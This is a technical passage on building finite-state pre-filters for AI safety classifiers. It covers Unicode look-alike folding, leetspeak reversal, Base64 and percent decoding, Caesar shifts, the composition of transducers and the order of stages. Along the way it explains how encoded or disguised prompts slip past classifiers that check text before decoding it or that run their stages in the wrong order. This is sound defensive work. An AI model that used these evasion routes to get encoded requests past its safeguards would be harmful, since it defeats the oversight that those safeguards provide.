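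Another option is to exempt the kinds of text that these stages damage most. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a Polish safety classifier whose normaliser replaces look-alike letters, repairs spacing, reduces repeated characters and reverses leetspeak, but protects numbers, web addresses and email addresses. The exemptions have to be narrow, because anything inside them reaches the classifier unchanged. They also have to be defined precisely, because a rule that protects only strings of digits would miss "1st" and "C47", which contain letters.

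A smaller table can also reduce false alarms. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) compared Unicode's full list of look-alikes with a shorter, hand-picked table for cleaning text before it was passed to nine detectors of AI-written text. The full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, and the shorter table removed 61.8%. But on human-written text with no disguised characters, the full list made four of the nine detectors wrongly flag more texts as AI-written, while the shorter table did not increase false alarms for any detector.

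A pre-filter can also keep several versions of the prompt. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audit their own filter for text that passes between language models and external tools. Its rule engine makes four versions of each input: the original, a normalised version, one with repeated characters reduced, and one in lower case. It then checks each version against all 93 of its patterns, so if the leetspeak table garbles a price or a piece of code, the filter still checks the original.

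*Phonemizing User-Generated Text* (2026) provides evidence for keeping the original text. It ran OpenAI's moderation model on 18,373 English, Korean and Vietnamese sentences before and after rewriting them in standard spelling. The verdict changed for 385 sentences (2.1%), and the share flagged rose from 7.02% to 7.63%, which implies that roughly 250 sentences gained a flag and 135 lost one. The comparison does not establish which verdicts were right, but a classifier given only the rewritten text would have missed the flags that only the original text triggered.

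If the pre-filter blocks a prompt whenever any version triggers the classifier, it catches both groups, but it also raises every version's false alarms. With four versions that each trigger a false alarm on 1% of harmless prompts, the combined rate could be as high as 4%. Checking four versions also takes about four times the computing power, which is a small increase for a list of patterns but a large one for a language model. A few versions can't cover every combination of readings. Given "1s1and", a version that reads "1" as "i" produces "isiand" and one that reads it as "l" produces "lsland", so both miss "island".

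## Decoding Base64, percent-encoding and fixed-shift ciphers

Base64 and ROT13 have no secret key, so anyone who recognises the method can read the text, though discussions of jailbreaks often call them "encryption". Josefsson (2006) warns in the Base64 specification, *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, that Base64 hides a password from view but "does not provide any computational confidentiality". Finite-state transducers can undo both methods, along with percent-encoding, hexadecimal, binary and Morse code. Finding the encoded text within a prompt is harder, because many ordinary words are also valid Base64.

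### Base64

Each of the 64 characters in Base64 stands for a number. The capital letters are 0 to 25, the small letters 26 to 51, the digits 52 to 61, and "+" and "/" are 62 and 63. A character therefore carries six bits. A byte has eight, so four characters encode three bytes. To decode "Y2F0", write the four numbers in binary:

| Character | Y | 2 | F | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 24 | 54 | 5 | 52 |
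| Bits | 011000 | 110110 | 000101 | 110100 |

Then cut the same 24 bits into groups of eight:

| Bits | 01100011 | 01100001 | 01110100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 99 | 97 | 116 |
| Letter | c | a | t |

A sequential transducer can do this one character at a time. It writes a byte as soon as it has eight bits and keeps the leftover bits in its state. After "Y" it has six bits and can't write anything yet. After "2" it has twelve, so it writes eight and keeps four. After "F" it has ten and keeps two. After "0" it has exactly eight, so it writes them and returns to its start state. Six leftover bits can take 64 values, four can take 16, two can take 4, and having none left is a single case. The decoder therefore has

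64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 states.

No sequential transducer can do the job with fewer, because each of the 85 cases leads to a different remaining output.

This count leaves out padding. Base64 uses equals signs to fill an incomplete final group of four characters, so a lone "c" becomes "Yw==". The "w" supplies the last two bits of the "c" and four spare bits. Josefsson requires encoders to set the spare bits to zero but lets decoders ignore them. A decoder that ignores them also turns "Yx==" and 14 other spellings into "c". A pre-filter should accept all of these spellings, because the main model may well decode them too. It should also accept the variant for web addresses, which uses "-" and "\_" instead of "+" and "/". This adds transitions but no states.

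### Registers and lookahead

An ordinary transducer needs a transition for every character in every state, so this decoder, with 85 states and 64 characters, needs 5,440. A symbolic transducer needs fewer, because one transition can cover all the characters that lead from one state to another, using a condition to match them and a formula to compute the output. The decoder then needs 64 transitions out of the start state, 64 × 16 out of the states with six leftover bits, 16 × 4 out of those with four, and 4 out of those with two, or 1,156 in total. Veanes, Mytkowicz and colleagues report 1,161 for their Base64 decoder in *Data-Parallel String-Manipulating Programs*. The other five probably handle padding and the end of the input.

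A symbolic transducer can also have a register, a variable that stores data between transitions. If the register holds the leftover bits, the states only have to record how many there are, so four states are enough. A register with a limited number of possible values could be replaced by extra states, so the machine is still finite-state. This would not be true of a register that held the sum of all the digits in a text, which has no limit.

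D'Antoni and Veanes (2013), in *Equivalence of Extended Symbolic Finite Transducers*, use lookahead instead, which lets one transition read several characters at once. Their Base64 decoder has one state and four rules. The main rule reads four characters with the numbers p, q, r and s, and writes three bytes:

- 4p + ⌊q/16⌋
- 16(q mod 16) + ⌊r/4⌋
- 64(r mod 4) + s

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. For "Y2F0" this gives 96 + 3 = 99, 96 + 1 = 97 and 64 + 52 = 116, the codes for "cat". The other three rules apply at the end of the input, when the last group has zero, one or two equals signs.

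Reading characters in groups reduced Veanes and colleagues' decoder from 1,161 transitions to 6. It also lets several processors decode a long text in parallel, because each group of four can be decoded separately. But this lookahead does not let the machine compute anything new when the alphabet is finite, because a transition that reads four characters can always be split into four that read one character each, with extra states in between.

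### Percent-encoding

In web addresses, a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits stands for a byte, so "%63%61%74" means "cat". Percent signs also occur in ordinary text, as in "50% off", and a decoder should leave those alone. For example, one JavaScript library for web addresses returns "invalid%ZZ%sequence" unchanged, according to documentation published by Tessl.

A one-pass decoder therefore can't write a percent sign until it has seen what follows. If a hexadecimal digit comes next, it has to store that digit as well, in case the character after it turns out not to be one. There are 22 possibilities for the stored digit, namely 0 to 9, a to f and A to F. Upper and lower case have the same value, but the decoder has to keep them apart so that it can write the original text back. With one state for ordinary text and one for a lone percent sign, that makes 24 states:

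| State | Next is a hex digit g | Next is % | Next is another character x | Input ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | write g | write nothing, go to "after %" | write x | write nothing |
| After % | write nothing, go to "after %g" | write %, stay | write %x, go to ordinary text | write % |
| After %h (22 states) | write the byte with hex code hg, go to ordinary text | write %h, go to "after %" | write %hx, go to ordinary text | write %h |

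The decoder never rereads its own output. It turns "%2563" into "%63", because "%25" stands for the percent sign itself, and only a second pass would give "c". (Encodings inside encodings have a section of their own.)

A decoder with lookahead needs only two states. In *Static Analysis of String Encoders and Decoders*, D'Antoni and Veanes describe nearly the same machine for a made-up code in which "#" and two decimal digits stand for a character. Their two-state version would need ten more states without lookahead, one for each possible first digit. The saving is much larger for HTML, where "&#99;" stands for "c". They estimate that a decoder for six-digit HTML codes needs about 100,000 transitions without lookahead, all of which can be replaced by one transition that uses it.

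Most of the entries in the table above only put back text that was not encoded. In their overview of the field, D'Antoni and Veanes note that programmers easily make mistakes when writing such cases by hand, and describe a kind of transducer that can roll back instead. If no pattern matches, it returns to where the attempt began and copies the next character unchanged.

### Hexadecimal, binary and Morse code

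The method of counting leftover bits works for other encodings of bytes too:

| Encoding | "cat" | Bits per character | Possible numbers of leftover bits | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal | 636174 | 4 | 0, 4 | 17 |
| Base64 | Y2F0 | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 85 |
| Base32 | MNQXI | 5 | 0 to 7 | 255 |
| Binary | 011000110110000101110100 | 1 | 0 to 7 | 255 |

A Morse letter has at most four dots and dashes, so 31 states are enough for the decoder to keep track of what it has read of the current letter. It writes the letter when it reaches the space that follows. Without the spaces, the code is ambiguous. The signs for "cat", run together as "-.-..--", also spell "kew" and "nxt", so the pre-filter has to choose between readings, as it does for leetspeak.

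### ROT13 and Caesar shifts

ROT13 shifts each letter thirteen places, so "cat" becomes "png". A one-state transducer can undo this with a table that maps each letter to its replacement. The same table encodes and decodes because thirteen is half of the alphabet's 26 letters.

A Caesar cipher works the same way but can use any shift. If the shift is unknown, the pre-filter can run 26 tables side by side, including the one that leaves the text unchanged. A single nondeterministic transducer can do this with one state per table. It starts in any one of the 26 states and stays there, so every input has 26 readings, whereas in leetspeak the number of readings can grow with the input's length.

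A language test then has to choose among the 26 readings. The simplest version accepts a reading if all its words are in a dictionary. A finite automaton can do this, so the combined machine is still finite-state. But one word often doesn't settle the shift, since "cold" moved three places along the alphabet is "frog", and both are in the dictionary. With a whole sentence, two readings are very unlikely to both consist of real words. A strict dictionary test can reject the correct reading if it contains names or misspellings, so it is better to score each reading by how common its letters or words are and pick the best. As with leetspeak, an unweighted finite-state transducer can't compare such scores in general, but an ordinary program needs only 26 running totals.

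If the classifier is a list of patterns, it can search all 26 readings and skip the language test. An automaton that finds "cat" has four states, so one that finds it under any shift needs at most 4 × 26 = 104. But short patterns turn up by chance. A rule for "cat" would flag every file name ending in ".png", because "png" is "cat" shifted by 13 letters.

This approach works only when a cipher has few possible tables. A cipher that can replace the alphabet with any rearrangement of it has 26! tables, about 4 × 10²⁶, too many to run side by side.

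### Finding the encoded text

A percent sign shows where percent-encoded text may begin, but Base64 has no such marker. A decoder has to look for runs of characters from the Base64 alphabet, which includes every English letter, so ordinary words can match. For example, "this" is a valid four-character Base64 group, but it decodes to the bytes 182, 24 and 172, which are not readable text because no UTF-8 character can begin with byte 182. The decoder should therefore decode each run and replace it only if the result is readable.

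When a pre-filter decodes a short run of Base64 characters, it should check the result for real words as well as printable characters, because ordinary text can also decode to printable characters. The word "ally", for example, decodes to "jYr". Of the 256 possible bytes, 95 are printable ASCII characters, so four random Base64 characters decode to three printable ones with probability (95/256)³, or about 1 in 20. For 16 random characters, which decode to twelve bytes, the probability is about 1 in 147,000, so checking for printable characters is enough for long runs.

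Josefsson mentions that Base64 text also has a characteristic probability distribution. For example, if the original text contains only lower-case letters and spaces, the first character in every group of four must be I, Y, Z, a, b, c, d or e, because the codes for those letters and the space begin with one of only eight six-bit sequences. An automaton can check this without decoding the text, although capitals, digits and punctuation add more possibilities.

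The start of a run can also be uncertain. In "decodeY2F0", no space separates the ordinary word from the encoded one. Decoding from the first letter puts the group boundaries in the wrong places, but there are only four possible alignments, so the program can try them all. Skipping the first two letters gives the groups "code" and "Y2F0", and the second decodes to "cat". The program then has to apply the readability test to parts of a run as well as to the whole.

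Line breaks and spaces raise a similar problem. Email software breaks Base64 into lines of at most 76 characters, and its decoders ignore any character outside the Base64 alphabet. In other cases, Josefsson requires decoders to reject such characters, partly because ignored characters can be used to evade string comparisons. If a pre-filter ignored spaces everywhere, a whole English sentence would become one long run, and a short encoded word inside it would be harder to find. Joining runs only across line breaks avoids most of this problem.

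The tentative decoding is a rational function if a finite automaton can carry out the readability test. A nondeterministic transducer guesses at the start of a run whether the decoded text will pass, writes either the decoded text or the original accordingly, and checks the guess as it reads. The function is not sequential if runs can have any length, because one unreadable byte at the end of a run can change the output from its first character. A deterministic one-pass machine would have to store the whole run, as ordinary software does.

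Other encodings need the same kind of test. "Decade" is valid hexadecimal but decodes to unreadable bytes. Numbers are harder to rule out because some decode to printable characters. For example, 2024 decodes to a space and a dollar sign, and 636174, which could be an order number, decodes to "cat". The percent-decoder also makes mistakes. It reads the "%ca" in "100%cat" as an encoded byte, but a UTF-8 check catches the error because "t" can't follow that byte. The test can be more lenient if the classifier also receives the original text.

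### Proving that decoders are correct

A decoder in a pre-filter is only useful if it recovers the right text. A proof can show this for inputs of every length, not just the ones tested. D'Antoni and Veanes combined an encoder and its decoder into one machine and used a program to check that it always returns its input unchanged. They also checked the reverse order, decoding and then encoding.

In *Static Analysis of String Encoders and Decoders*, D'Antoni and Veanes did this for a pair of programs that convert between UTF-8 and UTF-16, the format many programming languages use in memory. As a symbolic transducer without registers or lookahead, the encoder, which converts to UTF-8, has 5 states and 11 rules. The decoder has 1,284 states and 6,371 rules because it must store parts of characters that take up to four bytes. An older method, which lists every possible value of the registers,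 took 82 seconds to check encoding followed by decoding and 134 seconds to check the reverse. With lookahead, the checks took 0.123 and 0.215 seconds.

They also proved that the decoder accepts exactly the valid UTF-8 sequences. This matters for security because some invalid sequences are longer encodings of ordinary characters. Microsoft's web server once searched web addresses for a forbidden string before decoding these sequences, so it missed the string when a slash was written in a longer form. A safety classifier has the same weakness if it checks a prompt before the prompt is decoded.

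The method in that paper could run forever on some incorrect programs. In *Equivalence of Extended Symbolic Finite Transducers*, D'Antoni and Veanes gave an algorithm that always finishes, provided that each condition on a transition concerns one character at a time. If conditions can compare characters with each other and the alphabet is infinite, no algorithm can decide every case. The Base64 machines meet the requirement. The new algorithm found errors in faulty UTF-8 programs on which the old method had not terminated, and it proved four pairs of encoders and decoders correct:

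| Encoding | Encode, then decode | Decode, then encode |
|---|---|---|
| UTF-8 | 16 ms | 24 ms |
| Base64 | 53 ms | 19 ms |
| Base32 | 8 ms | 12 ms |
| Base16 (hexadecimal) | 2 ms | 1 ms |

The programs were written in Bek, a small language for string processing that compiles to JavaScript and C#, so the proofs apply to the compiled code only if the compiler is correct.

A pre-filter's decoder should recover any text from its encoding, but re-encoding the decoder's output need not reproduce its input. For example, if the decoder accepts both "Yw==" and "Yx==" as spellings of "c", then decoding "Yx==" and encoding the result gives "Yw==". D'Antoni and Veanes's Base64 decoder meets both conditions because it rejects "Yx==".

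## Composing the stages into one machine that runs in one pass

A pre-filter can run its stages one after another, each reading the previous one's output. If the stages are finite-state transducers, a program can instead combine them in advance into a single transducer, which turns the prompt into the final text without producing the intermediate versions.

### The product construction

Take two sequential transducers, A and B, where B reads what A writes. The combined machine has to record which state each of them is in, so its states are pairs (p, q), with p a state of A and q a state of B. A program builds it in five steps:

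1. Begin with the pair of start states.
2. Pick a pair (p, q) that still needs transitions, and a character a. In state p, A reads a, writes some string w and moves to a state p′.
3. Run B on w, starting in state q. B writes some string v and stops in a state q′.
4. Add a transition from (p, q) to (p′, q′) that reads a and writes v. If (p′, q′) is a new pair, it needs transitions too.
5. When every pair has its transitions, delete the dead ends, which are pairs from which the machine can never finish successfully.

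If A writes nothing, B stays in the same state. When the input ends, B processes A's final output and then adds its own. The program only adds pairs it reaches from the start, so it never creates one that no input can reach. Mohri (1997), in *Finite-State Transducers in Language and Speech Processing*, gives the transition formulas and credits Christian Choffrut with the first proof, in 1978, that two sequential transducers always combine into a sequential one.

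The simplest case is a chain of lookup tables. Suppose the first stage folds full-width characters to ordinary ones, the second folds case, and the third is a fixed leetspeak table that maps 0 to o, 4 to a and 7 to t. The input "Ｃ４Ｔ", in full-width characters, then changes like this:

| Input | After full-width folding | After case folding | After the leetspeak table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ｃ | C | c | c |
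| ４ | 4 | 4 | a |
| Ｔ | T | t | t |

Each stage has one state, so the combined machine also has one. It is a lookup table made of the first and last columns, and it takes no longer to run than any of the three stages alone. It turns 144 strings into "cat", since four characters map to "c", six to "a" and six to "t". The order of the stages matters, because a leetspeak table placed first would not match the full-width ４.

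Now put the 85-state Base64 decoder in front of this table. The decoder's states record the leftover bits, and the table has only one state to pair them with, so the combined machine has 85 × 1 = 85 states. The string "QzRU" is Base64 for "C4T":

| Reads | Leftover bits before | Decoder alone writes | Combined machine writes | Leftover bits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | none | nothing | nothing | 010000 |
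| z | 010000 | C | c | 0011 |
| R | 0011 | 4 | a | 01 |
| U | 01 | T | t | none |

The combined machine moves between states exactly as the decoder does. Only the outputs on its transitions are different.

### How many states the result needs

If A has m states and B has n, there are at most m · n pairs of states. For a longer chain, the bound is the product of all the state counts. One-state stages don't increase the total, and the space-squeezing machine at most doubles it.

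The composed machine often has far fewer states than the bound. Software often percent-encodes the Base64 characters "+", "/" and "=" in web addresses, where they have special meanings. A 24-state percent-decoder followed by the Base64 decoder gives up to 24 × 85 = 2,040 state pairs. After reading "%" and one hexadecimal digit, the percent-decoder waits for the second digit in one of 22 states. Only first digits from 2 to 7 can produce a byte in the Base64 alphabet, and a strict Base64 decoder rejects any other byte. The other 16 waiting states are therefore dead ends, which leaves 8 × 85 = 680 pairs.

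Larger stages make the bound more of a problem. Base64 decodes to bytes, while the lookup table reads characters. For plain English text these are the same, but a full-width letter takes three bytes in UTF-8, so the chain needs a UTF-8 decoder in the middle. The one that D'Antoni and Veanes checked has 1,284 states, which makes 85 × 1,284 = 109,140 pairs. All but one of its states are in the middle of a character, where the next byte has to begin with the bits 10. Of the 85 possible sets of leftover bits, only 22 fit with that, so at most

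85 + 22 × 1,283 = 28,311

pairs survive. That is still a small table for a computer, but a few more stages of this size would make it unmanageable.

A program can also run the machines side by side without building the pairs, keeping one current state for each machine and passing each character on as soon as it comes out. The memory needed is then the sum of the machines' sizes instead of the product, but passing the characters along takes some time. Another option is to combine only some of the stages. *Beyond Arabic* (2023) describes software that normalises Arabic-script text with transducers and, for efficiency, stores the stage for regional spelling conventions separately from the stage for visually identical spellings.

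### A chain of spelling rules

The method comes from linguistics. *Regular Models of Phonological Rule Systems* (Kaplan and Kay, 1994) studies rules of pronunciation and spelling that apply in a fixed order. In its example, the first rule changes an abstract nasal sound, written N, to "m" before p, b or m. The second changes every remaining N to "n". So "iNpractical" becomes "impractical", and "iNtractable" becomes "intractable".

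Kaplan and Kay turned each rule into a transducer and composed the two into a machine with three states. On an N, this machine can either write "m" and move to a state it can leave only on p, b or m, or write "n" and move to a state with no transition for those letters. The wrong choice fails on the next letter.

Their main reason for composing the rules was to run them backwards, from the written word to its abstract form. Undoing the second rule on "input" gives two candidates, "input" and "iNput". "iNput" is impossible, because the first rule would have turned it into "imput", but a program that undoes one rule at a time keeps it until it undoes the first rule. With many rules, the false candidates multiply. The composed machine drops "iNput" as soon as it reads the "p". Composition also helps when searching for every prompt that a pre-filter turns into a banned phrase, because that search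 runs the stages backwards too.

Kaplan and Kay credit C. Douglas Johnson with noticing in 1972 that such rules need only finite-state machines, as long as no rule rewrites its own output. Full decoding breaks this condition because it applies a decoder to its own output. Kaplan and Kay also point out that composition is associative. An engineer can therefore combine stages 2 and 3 first and add stage 1 later, as long as the stages stay in the same order.

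Turning a rule into a transducer can itself be slow. Kaplan and Kay's method composes six transducers for every rule. Mohri and Sproat found that its running time grew faster than exponentially with the length of the text the rule required after the replaced part, and they proposed a faster method that composes five simpler transducers.

Language models already use compiled normalisers of this kind. *SentencePiece* (2018) presents a program that splits text into the units a language model reads. The program first normalises the text, by default with NFKC, using rules compiled into one finite-state transducer. The rules are a list of character sequences and their replacements, and engineers can add to it. If several sequences match, the program applies the longest. A finite list cannot sort accents in runs of unlimited length, so the program handles only the combinations listed.

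### A very large alphabet

The 24-state percent-decoder needs more than 4.1 million ordinary transitions to cover Unicode's 172,808 characters, and combining it with the two-state space squeezer could double that. D'Antoni and Veanes write that this problem started research on symbolic automata, because practical regular expressions work on an alphabet of 2¹⁶ characters.

Symbolic transducers need far fewer transitions, and composition works directly on their conditions and formulas. Suppose a transition in the first machine applies to any character x that satisfies φ and writes f(x), and a transition in the second applies to any character y that satisfies ψ and writes g(y). The combined transition applies to x if φ(x) and ψ(f(x)) both hold, and it writes g(f(x)).

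For example, full-width capitals have the numbers 65,313 to 65,338, and subtracting 65,248 gives the ordinary capital. Case folding adds 32 to an ordinary capital. The combined transition applies to the same 26 full-width capitals and subtracts 65,216. It turns "Ｃ" (65,315) into "c" (99).

Some combinations of conditions can never hold. For example, folding a full-width digit never produces a capital letter, so the combined machine needs no transition for that case. In *Symbolic Finite State Transducers*, Veanes, Hooimeijer and colleagues remove such transitions while building the pairs, using a solver, a program that decides whether any value satisfies a set of conditions. They also proved that composing symbolic transducers always produces a symbolic transducer.

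This also holds if the transducers have registers, but the resulting machine is then much harder to analyse. According to D'Antoni and Veanes, most questions about such machines are undecidable, including whether the machine accepts any input. Restricting the registers to a limited number of values avoids this. Lookahead causes a different problem, because the pieces the first machine writes may not line up with the groups the second reads. For that case, D'Antoni and Veanes give a heuristic method that works for many practical programs but not all.

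### When one pass is enough

Sequential stages compose into a sequential machine, so most of a pre-filter can run in one pass. The stages that can be combined this way include the lookup tables, the removal of invisible characters, the space squeezer, ROT13 and the plain decoders for Base64 and percent-encoding.

It does not include tentative decoding, which decodes a run of characters only if all of it turns out to be readable. A nondeterministic transducer can guess the verdict, but a one-pass machine would have to store the whole run. In hexadecimal, 63, 61 and 74 stand for c, a and t, while ff is not a readable character. Compare two inputs:

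| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 6361616174 | caaat |
| 63616161ff | 63616161ff |

The inputs differ only in the last two digits, but one output begins with "c" and the other with "6". With n copies of "61" in the middle, the inputs are at distance 4, as Muscholl and Puppis define distance, and the outputs are at distance 3n + 6, so the function fails their test for being sequential.

The problem remains even if every byte counts as readable. Hexadecimal writes each byte as two digits, so a run with an odd number of digits isn't a whole number of bytes, and which case applies isn't known until the last digit. Mohri uses almost the same example, a function that replaces every x in a string of x's with "a" if the length is even and with "b" if it is odd.

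If the verdict is delayed by at most a fixed number of characters, a one-pass machine exists, but it may be very large. Veanes and colleagues describe a function that extracts every single character written between angle brackets, such as the "s" in "<s>". After reading "<s", the machine has to store the "s" until it checks whether the next character is ">". A nondeterministic symbolic transducer needs only a few states because it can guess whether ">" will follow. The deterministic version is 2¹⁶ times larger because it needs separate states for each of the 65,536 possible values of a 16-bit character. A register that holds one character avoids the extra states.

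A chain of stages can be sequential even if one of the stages is not. Recombining letters and accents is not a sequential function, but if the next stage splits them again and deletes the accents, the two stages together are equivalent to just deleting the accents, which takes one state. The composed machine is therefore worth testing for sequentiality, as well as the separate stages.

### The twinning test

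The usual test for whether a one-pass machine exists is the twinning property, which also goes back to Choffrut. It concerns pairs of paths through a nondeterministic transducer that read the same text and loop on the same part of it, each returning to the state it was in before that part. The remainders are what is left of the two outputs after removing their longest common beginning. The function is sequential if, for every such pair, both remainders are the same before and after the loop, and not sequential otherwise.

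In the hexadecimal example, one path guesses that the run is readable and the other that it is not. After "63", the first has written "c" and the second "63". Both can then read "61" any number of times:

| Text read so far | Path that decodes | Path that copies |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | c | 63 |
| 6361 | ca | 6361 |
| 636161 | caa | 636161 |

The outputs have no common beginning, so both are left over in full. This remainder grows with every "61", so the function fails the test.

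A program can run the test on the product of the machine with itself, as *Deciding Conjugacy of a Rational Relation* (2023) explains. Each state of this product is a pair of states that two paths can reach by reading the same text. Mohri credits Weber and Klemm (1995) with a polynomial-time algorithm, so the test is practical for fairly large machines.

If no exact one-pass machine exists, a nearly correct one might be good enough. Filiot, Jecker and colleagues (2025) show in *Approximate Problems for Finite Transducers* how to decide whether some sequential function always stays within a fixed number of edits of a given rational function. The function that moves the last letter of a word to the front has such an approximation, because leaving the word unchanged is never more than two edits from the correct output.

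Filiot and colleagues prove that the outputs the two paths write during a repeated part must be rotations of each other, as "ab" and "ba" are. Tentative decoding fails this condition because its outputs are "a" and "61", which have different lengths. Whatever a one-pass machine writes while it reads a long run, it makes more errors on at least one of the two endings as the run gets longer.

### Two passes, a buffer or both versions

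Elgot and Mezei proved in 1965 that any rational function can be computed by a left-to-right sequential transducer followed by a right-to-left one. The first transducer adds notes to the text, and the second uses them.

For a text made of hexadecimal digits and spaces, the first machine can copy the text and add a mark after each run of digits, ✓ if the run decodes to readable text and ✗ if it does not. It turns "636174 6361ff" into "636174✓ 6361ff✗". The second machine reads from right to left, so it reaches each mark before the run it belongs to. It decodes the digits in pairs after ✓ and copies them unchanged after ✗. Read from left to right, the result is "cat 6361ff". The first machine needs four states and the second needs 18, most of them to store one digit of a pair until the machine reads the other.

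*Modular Descriptions of Regular Functions* gives a method that works for every rational function. It starts with a nondeterministic transducer that has exactly one successful path for each valid input. The first pass labels each character with the set of states the transducer could be in just before reading it. The second pass works backwards from the final state of the successful path. At each character, exactly one state in the label leads to the current state, because a second would create another successful path. The machine moves to that state and writes the transition's output. With n states there can be up to 2ⁿ labels, but a program can store each one as n bits.

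*Towards an algebraic characterization of rational word functions* (2015) describes a variant in which one automaton reads the text from the left and another reads it from the right, without labelling it. The output for each character depends on the states of both automata at that position. Schützenberger introduced these "bimachines" in 1961, and they compute exactly the rational functions.

Ordinary software holds the run in a buffer until it ends, then writes either the original or the decoded version. *Modular Descriptions of Regular Functions* describes a formal counterpart, a machine that adds 1 to a binary number in a single pass. As it reads, it builds two strings, the number so far and that number plus 1, and it outputs the second at the end. The two strings can grow without limit, so this is no longer a finite-state machine.

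A fixed limit on the delay makes the stage sequential again. For example, the stage could decide whether to decode each block of 16 Base64 characters separately, so that no decision comes more than 16 characters late. Few random blocks of that length would pass the test by chance, but one bad byte in a long message would leave a block of Base64 in the middle of the decoded text. The buffer also has to be held in memory rather than in the transducer's states, because a separate state for each possible string of 15 characters would take about 10²⁷ states.

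Two one-pass machines can work on the same prompt, one copying it and the other decoding every run, and the classifier can check both results. A single finite-state transducer can't write both results one after the other. Even without any decoding, it would have to turn each text w into ww, and the set of all such doubled texts is not regular.

Sending both versions works well if the whole prompt is a single run, but it can fail if only part of the prompt is in Base64. With "this Y2F0", the unchanged copy still contains "Y2F0", and the decoded version turns "this" into unreadable bytes, so neither contains "this cat". With k runs, there are 2ᵏ ways to choose which to decode. *Multi-Sequential Word Relations* studies functions that a fixed number of one-pass machines can compute together. Decoding a single run only if the result is readable is such a function, because one machine can handle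 the readable runs and another the unreadable ones. However, no fixed number of these machines can make that choice separately for each run in a text with any number of runs.

Two passes probably work best for checking prompts, since the whole prompt has arrived before the classifier starts. One-pass machines are more useful for text that arrives bit by bit, such as the main model's answer.

### What composition does for speed

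*Fusing Effectful Comprehensions* (Saarikivi, Veanes and colleagues, 2017) describes a compiler that composes, or "fuses", processing stages written in C#. The compiler turns each stage into a symbolic transducer with registers, combines the transducers by building the reachable pairs of their states, and writes the result as a single C# program. A solver removes branches that can never run, first while the compiler builds the pairs and then in a separate search that considers what the registers can contain.

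Their introductory example combines a UTF-8 decoder for characters of one or two bytes with a program that reads a whole number. Each has two states, so there are four pairs of states. In two of these pairs, the decoder is in the middle of a two-byte character. Both are dead ends, because the digits 0 to 9 are all one-byte characters and the number reader would reject anything else. Without them, the fused program is identical to the number reader alone.

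Saarikivi and colleagues tested 15 chains on a desktop computer. On average, the fused programs were 3.4 times as fast as hand-written code and 2.6 times as fast as a more conventional fusion method, in which each stage calls the next directly for every item it produces. The hand-written programs stored each stage's full output before the next stage began, so an expert who combined the stages by hand would have written faster code. In a separate test, a fused HTML encoder was faster than Microsoft's hand-combined encoder on some texts and slower on others.

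Four of the chains begin with a Base64 or UTF-8 decoder and do some simple processing. Their speeds in megabytes per second were:

| Task | Fused | Hand-written | Direct calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode Base64 numbers, write the differences between neighbours | 57.7 | 19.9 | 22.7 |
| Decode Base64 numbers, take a running average, encode again | 41.9 | 80.1 | 34.4 |
| Decode UTF-8, count the lines | 624.6 | 569.7 | 277.2 |
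| Decode UTF-8, find the longest entry in a column | 198.1 | 37.4 | 113.6 |

Fusion does not always help. The hand-written program for the running average was almost twice as fast as the fused one, possibly because the hand-written programs used Microsoft's library functions where these existed. Compiling took between 6 seconds and about two minutes per chain, but a chain needs recompiling only when one of its stages changes.

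These differences hardly matter for a pre-filter in front of a language model. At 41.9 megabytes per second, the slowest fused speed in the table, a 10,000-byte prompt takes about 0.24 milliseconds. The slowest program in the study, an unfused chain running at 13 megabytes per second, would take 0.77 milliseconds. If the classifier takes 200 milliseconds, fusing the stages saves about a quarter of one percent of the total time. Running the classifier on a second version of the prompt takes nearly 400 times as much computing time as fusion saves, and calling a large translation model in one of the stages would also take far more time than fusion saves.

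Speed matters more if the classifier is a list of patterns, because such a list can run about as fast as the pre-filter. The patterns also form an automaton, which a program can compose with the stages so that one pass over the prompt both normalises and checks it. For other pre-filters, the better reason to compose the stages is that a program can analyse the resulting machine, for example to find every prompt that the chain turns into a given phrase.

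## The order of the stages and how to check it

The same stages can give different results in a different order. If a pre-filter decodes "Y2F0" from Base64 and then folds case, the result is "cat". If it folds case first, the decoder receives "y2f0", in which two of the four characters stand for different numbers:

| Character | y | 2 | f | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 50 | 54 | 31 | 52 |
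| Bits | 110010 | 110110 | 011111 | 110100 |

In groups of eight, these bits are the bytes CB, 67 and F4 in hexadecimal. They are not valid UTF-8 text, because CB begins a two-byte character and 67 can't complete it. A decoder that tests for readability therefore leaves "y2f0" as it is, and the classifier never receives the word "cat".

Decoding before lowercasing is much easier than trying to recover the lost capitals afterwards. There are four ways to capitalise "y2f0", and only "Y2F0" decodes to readable text. A run with 30 letters can be capitalised in more than a billion ways.

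Putting the leetspeak table before the decoder causes an error that is harder to notice. The table changes 0 to o, so "Y2F0" becomes "Y2Fo", which decodes to "cah" instead of "cat". All three characters are printable, so a simple readability test accepts the wrong word.

### Compatibility decomposition and the look-alike table

The long s (ſ) becomes "s" under NFKC and "f" under Unicode's look-alike table. Whichever stage runs first determines the result, because neither changes an ordinary "s" or "f". The word "loſt" becomes "lost" if NFKC runs first and "loft" if the table is applied first. Unicode's skeleton procedure also gives "loft", since it uses NFD, which leaves ſ unchanged.

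Paultendo counted 31 characters with this kind of conflict:

| Characters | Number | Look-alike table | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long s | 1 | f | s |
| Variants of capital I, such as bold or full-width | 16 | l | I |
| Variants of the digit 0 | 7 | O | 0 |
| Variants of the digit 1 | 7 | l | 1 |

The count is for Unicode 16. All 31 characters appear in NFD, so version 18's removal of unused lines from the table does not affect them. But the Unicode Consortium also added and corrected other entries, so the total may have changed.

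A pre-filter should run NFKC or NFKD first, because someone who writes "loſt" means "lost", and a bold 1 is still a 1. Many of the table's entries are then unnecessary. Of about 1,400 entries that map a single character to a Latin letter or digit, paultendo's program removed the 31 conflicting ones and 766 others that NFKC already handles, leaving 605.

The shorter table only works after NFKC. If an engineer moves it in front of NFKC, it misses bold and full-width letters, and no error message appears. Software varies in whether it normalises text before the lookup. For example, django-registration, a package for website sign-up forms, looks up the raw characters of each user name, according to paultendo's *confusable detection without nfkc*.

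### A workable order

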